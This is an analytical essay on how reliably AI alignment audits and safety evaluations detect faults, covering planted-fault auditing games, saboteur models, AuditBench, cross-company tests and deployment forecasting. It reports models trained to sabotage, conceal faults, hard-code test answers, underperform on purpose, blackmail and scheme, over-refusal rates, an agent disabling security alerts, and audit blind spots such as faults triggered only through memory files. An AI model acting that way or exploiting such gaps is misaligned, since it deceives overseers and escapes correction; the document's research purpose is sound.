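Because a human game needs new players every time, Anthropic built AI agents that can repeat the audit as often as necessary.

Anthropic's investigator agent won the hidden-objective game 13% of the time. A coordinating agent that combined the findings of many runs won 42% of the time. The coordinator started with ten reports, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on Anthropic's work. If each report had an independent 13% chance of containing the answer, at least one would contain it 75% of the time. The coordinator may therefore often have received the right answer and failed to pick it out. Anthropic also used this game while developing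 the agent, so both rates could be higher than they would be on a new game.

The agent needed either interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, or a tool for searching the training data. This finding comes from many more than four runs, and it supports the view that access explains the human result.

Anthropic then tested three agents on ten simpler faults, which it created by giving a model written instructions to behave in a certain way. The agents had different jobs:

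- The evaluation builder received a description of the fault and had to write a test that separated the faulty model from a normal one. It succeeded in 88% of runs.
- The red-teaming agent didn't know the fault. It held two conversations for each of 255 starting instructions, and software kept the 60 most concerning. These conversations exposed 7 of the 10 faults.
- The investigator, in a version that could only chat, also had to discover the fault for itself, with 50 runs per fault.

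In December 2025 Anthropic tested its evaluation generator, Bloom, on the same ten faults (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Like the evaluation builder, Bloom starts from a description. It generated 50 conversations with each faulty model and 50 with its normal counterpart, and distinguished the two models in nine of the ten pairs.

| Planted fault | Evaluation builder | Red-teaming agent | Investigator | Bloom |
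|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding answers to software tests | Missed | Missed | Missed | Separated |
| Doing deliberately weak research | Missed | Missed | Missed | Separated |
| Self-promotion | Missed | Not specified | Found | Not separated |
| The other seven | 7 | 6 or 7 | 7 | 7 |

The red-teaming agent and the investigator have a high overlap of 7/8, or 0.88. A capture-recapture estimate from their lists gives 7 × 8/7 = 8 faults in total, so a developer without the answer key would conclude that the investigator had found everything, when there were actually ten faults. This is the same error as in the earlier example of easy and hard faults, but in real AI audits.

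The agents also missed the same faults far more often than chance would predict. They missed 3, 3 and 2 faults, and 2 of these were missed by all three. If the misses had been random, the expected number missed by all three would be 0.18. One likely reason is that the agents' tests shared a gap. A model with the hard-coding fault cheats only on programming problems it can't solve, and Boyer notes that the red-teaming agent's coding problems weren't very hard. The weak-research fault is difficult to detect because it looks like ordinary incompetence.

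Whether a fault counts as "missed" depends on the success rate the researchers require. If the evaluation builder succeeded in every run on the seven faults it handled well, its overall rate of 88% means that it still succeeded in about 60% of runs on the other three.

Bloom found no difference in self-promotion between the normal model and the one with that fault planted. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that this result was correct, because the normal model promoted itself about as much as the faulty one. Planting a fault gives researchers a known answer only if they check that the comparison model doesn't already have the fault.

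Bloom's result also depended on which model held the conversations. One planted fault made a model grow excessively peppy as a conversation went on. For this fault, the scores of the faulty and normal models differed by about 1 point on a 10-point scale when GPT-5 held the conversations, and by about 6 points when other models did.

These faults are also easier to expose than trained ones in at least one way, because the instructions that created them were part of the conversation, while a fault learned in training has no such text. Boyer says the red-teaming agent sometimes used the instructions in the conversation to uncover a fault.

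### Petri and the saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a harder test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to hide it. They added two benign models and ran Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, on all five with the settings of a real pre-release audit. Each audit produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. An Anthropic researcher who normally does this job before releases then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

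| Model | Petri's summary and average scores | Researcher using Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious saboteur | Flagged | Flagged |
| Subtle saboteur, trained on coding and questions | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Subtle saboteur, trained on coding and invented documents | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Two benign models | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The researcher got all five right, which someone guessing at random would do one time in 32. The overlap between the automated results and the researcher's answers is 1/3. Because the correct answers are known, we can tell that the disagreement comes entirely from saboteurs missing from the automated results.

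Petri's summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, and in one transcript a model wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. But the overall report left these examples out, and they were too few to raise the average scores. Many other transcripts, including some from the benign models, contained milder misbehaviour. The human and Petri differed in how they interpreted the same transcripts, but someone who compared only the headline results would have concluded that they found different failures.

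Treutlein and colleagues point out that the automated scores alone would have identified every saboteur if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. The benign models' worse behavior made the game harder than a real audit, but it was easier in other ways because the saboteurs did not try to hide and also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

The sample is very small. Three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and the lack of false alarms on two benign models provides almost no information about the audit's false-alarm rate.

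### AuditBench

AuditBench is large enough to compare methods properly. To build it, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 faults in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, secretly favouring Russia's interests, and praising everything Anthropic's researchers write while treating other people normally. They planted each fault in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate the fault or on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it.

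At this stage many of the models confessed when asked. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents confessed on about half of the test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method had them imitate examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen faults with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

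An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then examined each model. At the end it made ten guesses about the fault, and a judge model checked whether any was right. The agent could always chat with its target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model.

| What the agent had | Share of runs that identified the fault |
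|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Plain prompting tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A control that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prompting tools run in bulk by a helper model | 51.6% to 58.0% |

The prompting tools get a model to produce text outside its usual role. The agent can write the opening words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or give it raw text to continue. None of these tools helped when the agent operated them itself. The bulk versions did help. In those, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the responses. The gain therefore combines the effects of better tool use and many more attempts, since the tools' output didn't count toward the agent's 25,000-token limit. An experiment with the same number of prompts in both versions would separate these effects.

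Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault. The agent always makes ten guesses, so even a successful run may include nine wrong ones. The success rates are useful for comparing tools, but they don't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm.

#### Good evidence that didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained enough evidence to identify the fault. Several tools that did well on this test added little or nothing when the agent used them. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

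In two thirds of the runs that offered a raw text completion tool, the agent never used it. Agents with the plain version of the tool succeeded only about 15% of the time on faults that the bulk version reliably exposed in models trained on documents.

Some tools also misled agents. Models pushed towards honesty tended to admit to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted effort on these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of those that read the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself.

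Finally, agents sometimes saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries directly described one model's rising enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. For a model that hard-codes test answers, an interpretability tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

Two auditors can therefore collect the same evidence and report different faults, like the usability evaluators who watched the same tapes. The gap also casts some doubt on the red-teaming agent's 7 out of 10. According to Boyer's notes, Anthropic scored this agent by the share of conversations that showed the fault, so a reviewer who didn't already know the fault might not have recognised it.

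#### Different tools for different faults

Results differ widely between faults, which the averages do not show. The first two rows of the table cover all four versions of a model, and the third covers only the document-trained version with the milder concealment training.

| Planted fault | Chat only | With an extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
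| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 (interpretability features), 15 of 16 (bulk prompting) |

If runs are independent, adding a plain-chat run to a Petri run would find the first two faults no more often than running Petri twice. Either pair of runs would find a given fault 85% of the time, averaged over the two faults, compared with 73% for two plain-chat runs. Petri and plain chat look complementary on these faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest, only if the comparison leaves out repeated runs.

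That may be unfair to the combination. Petri's transcripts stayed the same across the 16 runs on each model, so a second run would add less information than the calculation assumes. Petri was also at a disadvantage throughout because it used its default starting instructions. Most of these set up opportunities for dramatic sabotage, while many of the planted faults are matters of tone or opinion.

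### The detection rate of a real audit

Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in July 2026 that the detection rate of pre-release alignment assessments is poorly established. Anthropic's published exercises support this. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists tests of Anthropic's auditing methods against models with known faults. The table leaves out the human game with the hidden objective.

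| Faulty models | Detected | Normal models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with faults set by instructions | 7 | Not reported |
| Four trained with realistic variants of Anthropic's own process | 4 | All 4 showed some concerning behaviour |
| Three saboteurs | 3 (1 without human help) | 0 of 2 |
| One that inserts bugs under special conditions | 0 | Not reported |

Auditing detected the planted fault in 14 of 18 models, or 78% (95% confidence interval 52% to 94%). Anthropic writes that auditing succeeded in every exercise before the last one, which is true if each exercise counts once, but the first row includes three misses.

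The width of that interval matters to anyone relying on a clean audit. If a model without faults always passes, then at a detection rate of 52%, passing multiplies the odds that a model has no fault of this kind by about 2. At 94%, it multiplies them by about 16. The interval also covers only random error. Anthropic chose the faults, and a different selection could have given almost any rate.

The model that escaped detection inserted bugs and flaws into code, but only after it had worked on several separate occasions with the same external memory file, which carries notes from one session to the next. An audit can't detect this fault without recreating those conditions, so more conversations of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Anthropic had picked a behaviour that would be hard to find, but hadn't trained the model to deny it.

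Anthropic considers this result consistent with what it already claimed for its audits, which is that they may miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in its tests or in trial use inside the company. It gives several reasons for still thinking the overall risk is very low:

- The planted behaviour wouldn't have appeared in the company's current internal use, so a real model with the same fault would have done no harm there unless working practices changed.
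- Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the harmful behaviour, and its monitoring of training detected the data that caused it.
- Audits are better at finding the kind of misalignment that worries the company most. A model that pursues a bad goal in most situations gives an auditor many chances to notice, while one that misbehaves only in a narrow set of circumstances gives few.
- Tests of secret-keeping suggest that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably hide a consistent bad goal throughout an audit. Anthropic has moderate confidence in this, partly because the tests don't closely match the real situation.

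The argument about internal use is the weakest, since working practices change often and memory files are not unusual. The argument from monitoring is stronger, but it supports the safeguards as a whole, and the audit's own detection rate remains as uncertain as before. A reader of a safety report that says "the audit found no dangerous goals" still doesn't know how likely the audit was to find them if there were any.

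The argument about consistent bad goals is plausible, and the results for the saboteurs give it some support, since Petri found clear examples even for models that committed egregious sabotage in less than 1% of ordinary users' coding tasks. But no published exercise has tested the argument on a capable model that pursues a bad goal everywhere and tries to hide it from the auditor.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

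These figures are useful only if planted faults are about as hard to find as accidental ones, and there are reasons to expect them to be either easier or harder.

Planted faults may be easier to find because planting leaves traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse. An error in their own training data also left an accidental trace, causing some models to invent the user's reply after finishing an answer. This happened in 20% of the audit transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Otherwise, an auditor could have learned to spot the faulty models by a glitch unrelated to the fault.

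Planted faults may be harder to find than accidental ones because the people who plant them can choose a behaviour that auditors are unlikely to trigger, as Anthropic did with the memory file. Nobody chooses accidental faults this way, though a model may have learned to hide them.

AuditBench provides the best evidence that the way a fault is planted affects how easily it is found. For the same 14 faults, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% in document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but 22.2% in conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training. The ranking of the tools also changed. Bulk text completion reached 86.6% in the first group, but in the second no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Since changing how the same faults are planted can more than halve the detection rate, neither the rates nor the ranking of the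 tools can be assumed to hold for natural faults.

The faults in the four models trained with variants of Anthropic's own process are the closest to natural ones, because they developed during realistic training. The automated audit rated all four models less aligned than their normal counterparts, and a short manual review found serious deception in each of the four. These results are encouraging, but the review also found milder problems in the normal models. An auditor examining a new release would also have no normal counterpart to compare it with.

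Evidence from naturally occurring faults is mixed. Anthropic says its red-teaming agent found behaviours described in the company's Claude 4 report, including a tendency to drift into what it called "spiritual bliss". Boyer notes that the investigator found that production models would generate harmful content but did not find subtler behaviours such as blackmail. After later cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe.

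These cases can't be turned into a detection rate, because a natural fault that every method misses is never counted. Developers could get closer to one by rerunning an old audit on an old model after real use has revealed a failure, with auditors who don't know what the failure was. This would test the audit on known, natural faults, but only those that somebody eventually noticed.

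## Different organisations testing the same model

A second organisation can also check a test by testing the same model, which doesn't require a planted fault. If the results differ, the cause may be the methods, the testers' access, the model version or the testers' incentives. In published comparisons, several of these usually differ at once.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

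In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Each company also reported results for its own models, so there are two sets of results for the same six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their models so the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests.

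*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. Most of Anthropic's results came from an AI auditor that improvised long conversations from 250 starting instructions, with Claude Opus 4 as the judge. OpenAI (2025) relied more on fixed tests, including jailbreak prompts, factual questions and 13 scenarios that give an agent a reason to deceive.

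| Failure | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 stand out, o4-mini worse than o3 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 stand out, o4-mini about as resistant as o3 |
| Sycophancy | Every model to some degree, o3 least | Not tested |
| Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission | Every model, occasionally | Not tested |
| Refusing harmless requests | Rare, most common in o3 | Claude models declined up to 70% of factual questions |
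| Inventing facts | Not tested | More common in o3 and o4-mini than in the Claude models |
| Obeying a user over the system prompt | Not tested | Claude models level with o3 or slightly better |
| Scheming against the people in charge | Blackmail more common in o3 than in o4-mini | Less common in o3 than in o4-mini |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings match most clearly on harmful requests. Anthropic's auditor often gave the model a permissive system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and then asked for help, for instance with planning an attack on a sporting event. OpenAI disguised its requests, for example by putting them in the past tense. The two companies used different prompts and different judges but both singled out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the result probably isn't caused by one company's test setup. The companies agree on a category of harm and a rough ranking, but neither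 report gives a count of the specific behaviours that both companies found.

The organisations' results differ on o4-mini, perhaps because seeing through a disguised request is a different skill from resisting a permissive system prompt. The difference is not visible in Bowman and colleagues' own summary, which describes both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as the Claude models.

Anthropic also got conflicting results on o3 from two of its own auditors. The main auditor found o3 comparable to or better than the Claude models on most measures. A second auditor, which had no starting scenarios and mostly tried short, single-turn conversations, ran 50 times on each model and found no such advantage in resisting misuse. The company, the target and the type of access were the same, so the difference must come from the method or from chance. The second auditor also used a different Claude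 model, judge and way of adding up the harm, and any of these could be responsible.

### An automatic grader's mistakes

OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader.

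In one example, a landlord who despises certain groups asks what to tell prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination, then listed lawful criteria such as income and rental history. Opus 4 gave much the same criteria without the refusal. The grader passed Sonnet 4 and failed Opus 4. It made mistakes on every model's responses, but more often on those of the two Claude models, which tended to redirect a request where other models refused bluntly.

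The choice of metric probably made this worse. OpenAI reported the average score on the most harmful tenth of the attempts, which is where the grader's false positives collect. Suppose a perfectly safe model answers all 1,200 prompts and the grader wrongly marks 36 of the answers (3%) as completely harmful, giving them 0 instead of 1. The average over all the prompts is still 0.97, but all 36 errors fall in the worst 120, where the average drops to 84/120, or 0.70.

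### Refusals and invented facts

The two reports disagree on which company's models refuse too much. Anthropic looked for unnecessary refusals in high-stakes scenarios, such as routine work for a security team, and found clear cases in about 4% of o3's conversations and less than 1% of Sonnet 4's. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, and there the Claude models refused far more often. Sonnet 4 declined to name the building where a well-known YouTuber had got married, citing privacy. Both results can be right, because declining security work and declining to guess a fact are different behaviours.

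The results on invented facts depend on what the rate is a share of. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI found that o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 300 | 150 | 150 | 15% | 50% |
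| Bold model | 950 | 475 | 475 | 47.5% | 50% |

The model that answers more questions invents facts about three times as often per question as the other model, but exactly as often per answer. It also gives about three times as many correct answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, which the test doesn't measure. OpenAI adds that these questions are almost trivial for current models with web search, so the result is of little use for judging products that can search.

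### Tests built around one company's models

Many of the tests began as attacks on the tester's own models, which can distort a comparison. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. A red team collects 200 prompts on which model A fails, then gives the same prompts to model B. Model A fails on all 200 if it behaves consistently, while model B fails on about 10. Model A therefore looks 20 times worse, even though both models have the same overall failure rate.

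In one test, OpenAI took conversations in which human red-teamers had led particular OpenAI models to break their system prompts, and replayed them exactly on other models. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI says is to be expected because the prompts were aimed at its own models.

OpenAI had likewise developed almost all of its 13 scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models. It ran each scenario 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. That isn't quite evidence that they are equal, because if the scenarios were harder on OpenAI's models, the Claude models might do worse on neutral ones. The bias may be small, however, because o3-mini, the main model OpenAI used to develop the scenarios, wasn't one of the six tested.

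Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind and had to modify them for o3 and o4-mini. In the modified version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. In OpenAI's scenarios, o4-mini did worse than o3 on average. But those scenarios mostly tested whether an agent would break a promise, falsely claim to have finished a task or sabotage its work, and each model did especially badly on a few of them. A model can easily do better on average in such scenarios and still be more likely to resort to blackmail.

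### What the two companies said about comparability

Neither company presented its results as a precise comparison. Bowman and colleagues write that their auditor's absolute scores aren't meaningful, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of starting instructions, but that clear differences between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour. They think the blackmail scenarios are best used as existence proofs. OpenAI says that differences in access and familiarity make a fair, exact comparison difficult.

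Anthropic's auditing software passed tool commands as ordinary text, a format built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. Often the model claimed to be using a tool and then stopped, which could make it look deceptive, or look safe because it never took the harmful action. In a separate test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributes most of that gap to how well each model worked with its software.

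The companies also tested Claude in different settings. Anthropic's auditor talked to it with extended reasoning off, while OpenAI usually left reasoning on. In OpenAI's results, Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without it, so the two companies were in effect testing somewhat different systems.

Each company had a commercial reason to make its rival look bad, but several of the findings favour the rival. Anthropic reported that o3 was as well aligned as its own models or better, and OpenAI attributed most of Claude's apparent weakness to jailbreaks to OpenAI's own grader. These findings somewhat reduce the concern about biased reporting, but not about biased choice of tests, and the companies exchanged results before publishing. A cleaner design would have each company run both sets of tests on all six models. Differences between the companies on the same test would then show the effect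 of the tester, and differences between tests run by the same company would show the effect of the method.

No second exchange of this kind appears to have taken place in 2026. Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they take so much organising, and suggested that releasing test materials publicly would scale better.

### Joint tests by government institutes

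The international network of AI safety institutes has instead tried having many organisations follow a single protocol. In a 2025 exercise, institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated a common set of prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and used both an AI judge and human reviewers to assess the responses.

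The strength of the models' safeguards varied between languages, as did the AI judge's reliability compared with people. Some of the apparent differences in safeguards may therefore come from the judge. The institutes also found that prompts had to be adapted to local culture as well as translated, and that human reviewers needed clearer guidelines. A shared protocol removes some differences between sites, but the translation and the reviewers still change with the language.

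A later exercise tested agents. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The exercise was mainly meant to find problems in the testing methods, so its results are a poor basis for ranking models.

### Outside results in system cards

Developers sometimes publish outside results alongside their own. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes two measurements of deception. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found deceptive actions in about 4% of its test runs with GPT-5 and about 8% with o3. In conversations chosen to represent ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's responses and 4.8% of o3's as deceptive.

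Apollo and OpenAI found similar improvements, with both rates falling by about half, but Apollo's rates were nearly twice as high. There was little reason to expect the levels to match. Apollo wrote scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception, while OpenAI could draw on data about how people use its product, which outsiders usually can't see. OpenAI also describes its outside assessments as open-ended work in which each team applies its own methods.

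According to Anthropic's Claude 4 report, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests of early versions. It concluded that later training had largely fixed them, and released the finished model. The two organisations agreed about the early version, and their findings seem to conflict only if Apollo's result is compared with the finished model.

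Outside testers can avoid this problem if they receive both versions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its outside assessors had early checkpoints of o3 (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. Testing both lets an assessor check whether a failure it found in an early checkpoint is gone from the final candidates.

Organisations may also test the same version of a model with different safeguards, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cybersecurity tests use weakened safeguards to measure what a model is capable of. Their results will look worse than those from tests of the public product. A similar gap can appear within one company's results. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a trend it takes seriously, which came mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.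 In its alignment tests overall, however, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring tests measure what the model can do when told to, while the alignment tests overall measure what it tends to do.

### Good on one failure, bad on another

A single tester that applies the same methods to every developer can still reach very different verdicts on one of them. Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and uses it to publish results from 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, and one for prompt injection.

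OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest reward-hacking rates, including 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated 8.0% to 19.5% of the time (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The order changed on prompt injection, where two of those Gemini models, Argon and Carbon, were the hardest to attack, according to iAfrica. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon. A company might well choose Gemini for an agent that reads emails from strangers, but might not for one that works unsupervised.

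These results don't contradict each other, because resisting someone else's instructions and refraining from shortcuts are different traits. A claim such as "outside tests found Google's models safer" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the type of failure.

The developer's name is also a poor guide to how a particular model will perform. Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a reward-hacking rate of 18.6%, while Gemini 4 Neon, released within a week of it, had a rate of 8.0%. In an earlier competition run by Gray Swan, human attackers found Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the easiest of 13 models to subvert by prompt injection. Schneier noted that in July 2026 Muse Spark had the best result of any non-Anthropic model on Gray Swan's benchmark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. The benchmark has changed since the competition, so these figures don't measure Google's progress precisely, but an old ranking would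 mislead a buyer today.

Small differences between scores in the tracker should be interpreted cautiously. The reward-hacking rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

Different organisations sometimes agree. On the tracker, 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also ranked an earlier OpenAI model above an earlier Google one at resisting such requests. Agreement among Gray Swan's own tests is weaker evidence, because Gray Swan uses its competitions as a source of attacks for its tests. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to attack both on the prompt injection benchmark, where attacks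 succeeded 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and in a public competition in November.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's very poor prompt injection result suggests that Gray Swan didn't treat its partner leniently, but that result can't show whether business interests affect which failures Gray Swan chooses to measure.

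### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testers who depend on a developer for access face a stronger version of this problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by it.

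In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would examine its models from the inside. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project that combines the most kinds of evidence. Six people will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. They will examine four questions:

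- whether training rewarded subversion
- whether demanding tests can provoke it
- whether it has happened when OpenAI's staff used the models
- whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it

The different kinds of evidence can cover each other's gaps. Internal use might expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, and training records might reveal a reward for bad behaviour that hasn't yet appeared in tests or internal use. But the answer to the last question affects how much confidence the second and third answers deserve. If the monitors can't detect subversive reasoning, a clean record from internal use is much weaker evidence, and so is a clean test that relied on the same monitors.

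The other projects are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, which evaluates the capabilities and behaviour of AI systems, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

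Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors need to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

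Publication rules also affect what readers can conclude. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the terms, reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which helps readers distinguish a problem Apollo never found from one it couldn't report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

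METR's project comes closest to a direct comparison of findings. METR will examine checkpoints and records from a training run that OpenAI's monitors have already covered, looking for failures the monitors missed. Model version and access would therefore differ far less between the two than in most outside tests. But METR will also receive the monitors' records, and if its staff read them first, any overlap in findings will partly reflect what OpenAI had already told them. METR could keep the two sets of findings separate by listing its own before opening the monitors' records.

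## Test results compared with behaviour in real use

After releasing a model, a developer can check the results of every kind of test against how the model behaves in real use. Suppose a benchmark shows a new model failing half as often as the old one, but in real use it fails twice as often. The benchmark's forecast was wrong, even if a red team and an automated audit had agreed with it.

### What records of real use leave out

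Researchers have no list of the failures in records of real use, as they do for faults they planted. A person or a judge model has to find the failures, and will miss some. An agent can also interfere with the monitoring. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took the instruction to include the monitoring system's notifications.

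Finding rare failures requires very large samples. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

The rate also depends on which users the records cover. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from the research group Transluce's own work. Of the public sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, compared with 0.0%, after rounding, of Transluce's. A test that correctly predicted one rate would have been badly wrong about the other. The two groups may have used different models and set them different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that Transluce's staff supervise their agents better.

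Most records of real use are private. Outside evaluators usually can't compare test results with them, and developers can analyse only the records that their agreements with users allow.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for forecasting how often a model will fail before users have access to it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

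1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader model labels each reply for every known kind of failure. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that failure.
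5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, if the grader flags 25 of 250,000 replayed replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. If it later flags 15 per 100,000 in real use, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

This design removes most of the differences that make failure rates hard to compare. The requests come from nearly the same population, the model gets one attempt at each, and the same judge grades the responses before and after release. But if the judge makes the same errors both times, comparing the rates won't reveal them. If it misses half of all failures each time, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

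The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to false claims about finished work. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business customers, OpenAI's staff, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for them.

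The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. They did this after the model's release because they had improved the method in the meantime. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The least demanding check is whether a forecast gets the direction of change right. The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test made of real prompts that had caused failures. Such tests existed for nine kinds of failure, which gave 27 comparisons over three changes of model.

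| Change in the rate in real use | Comparisons | Replay correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
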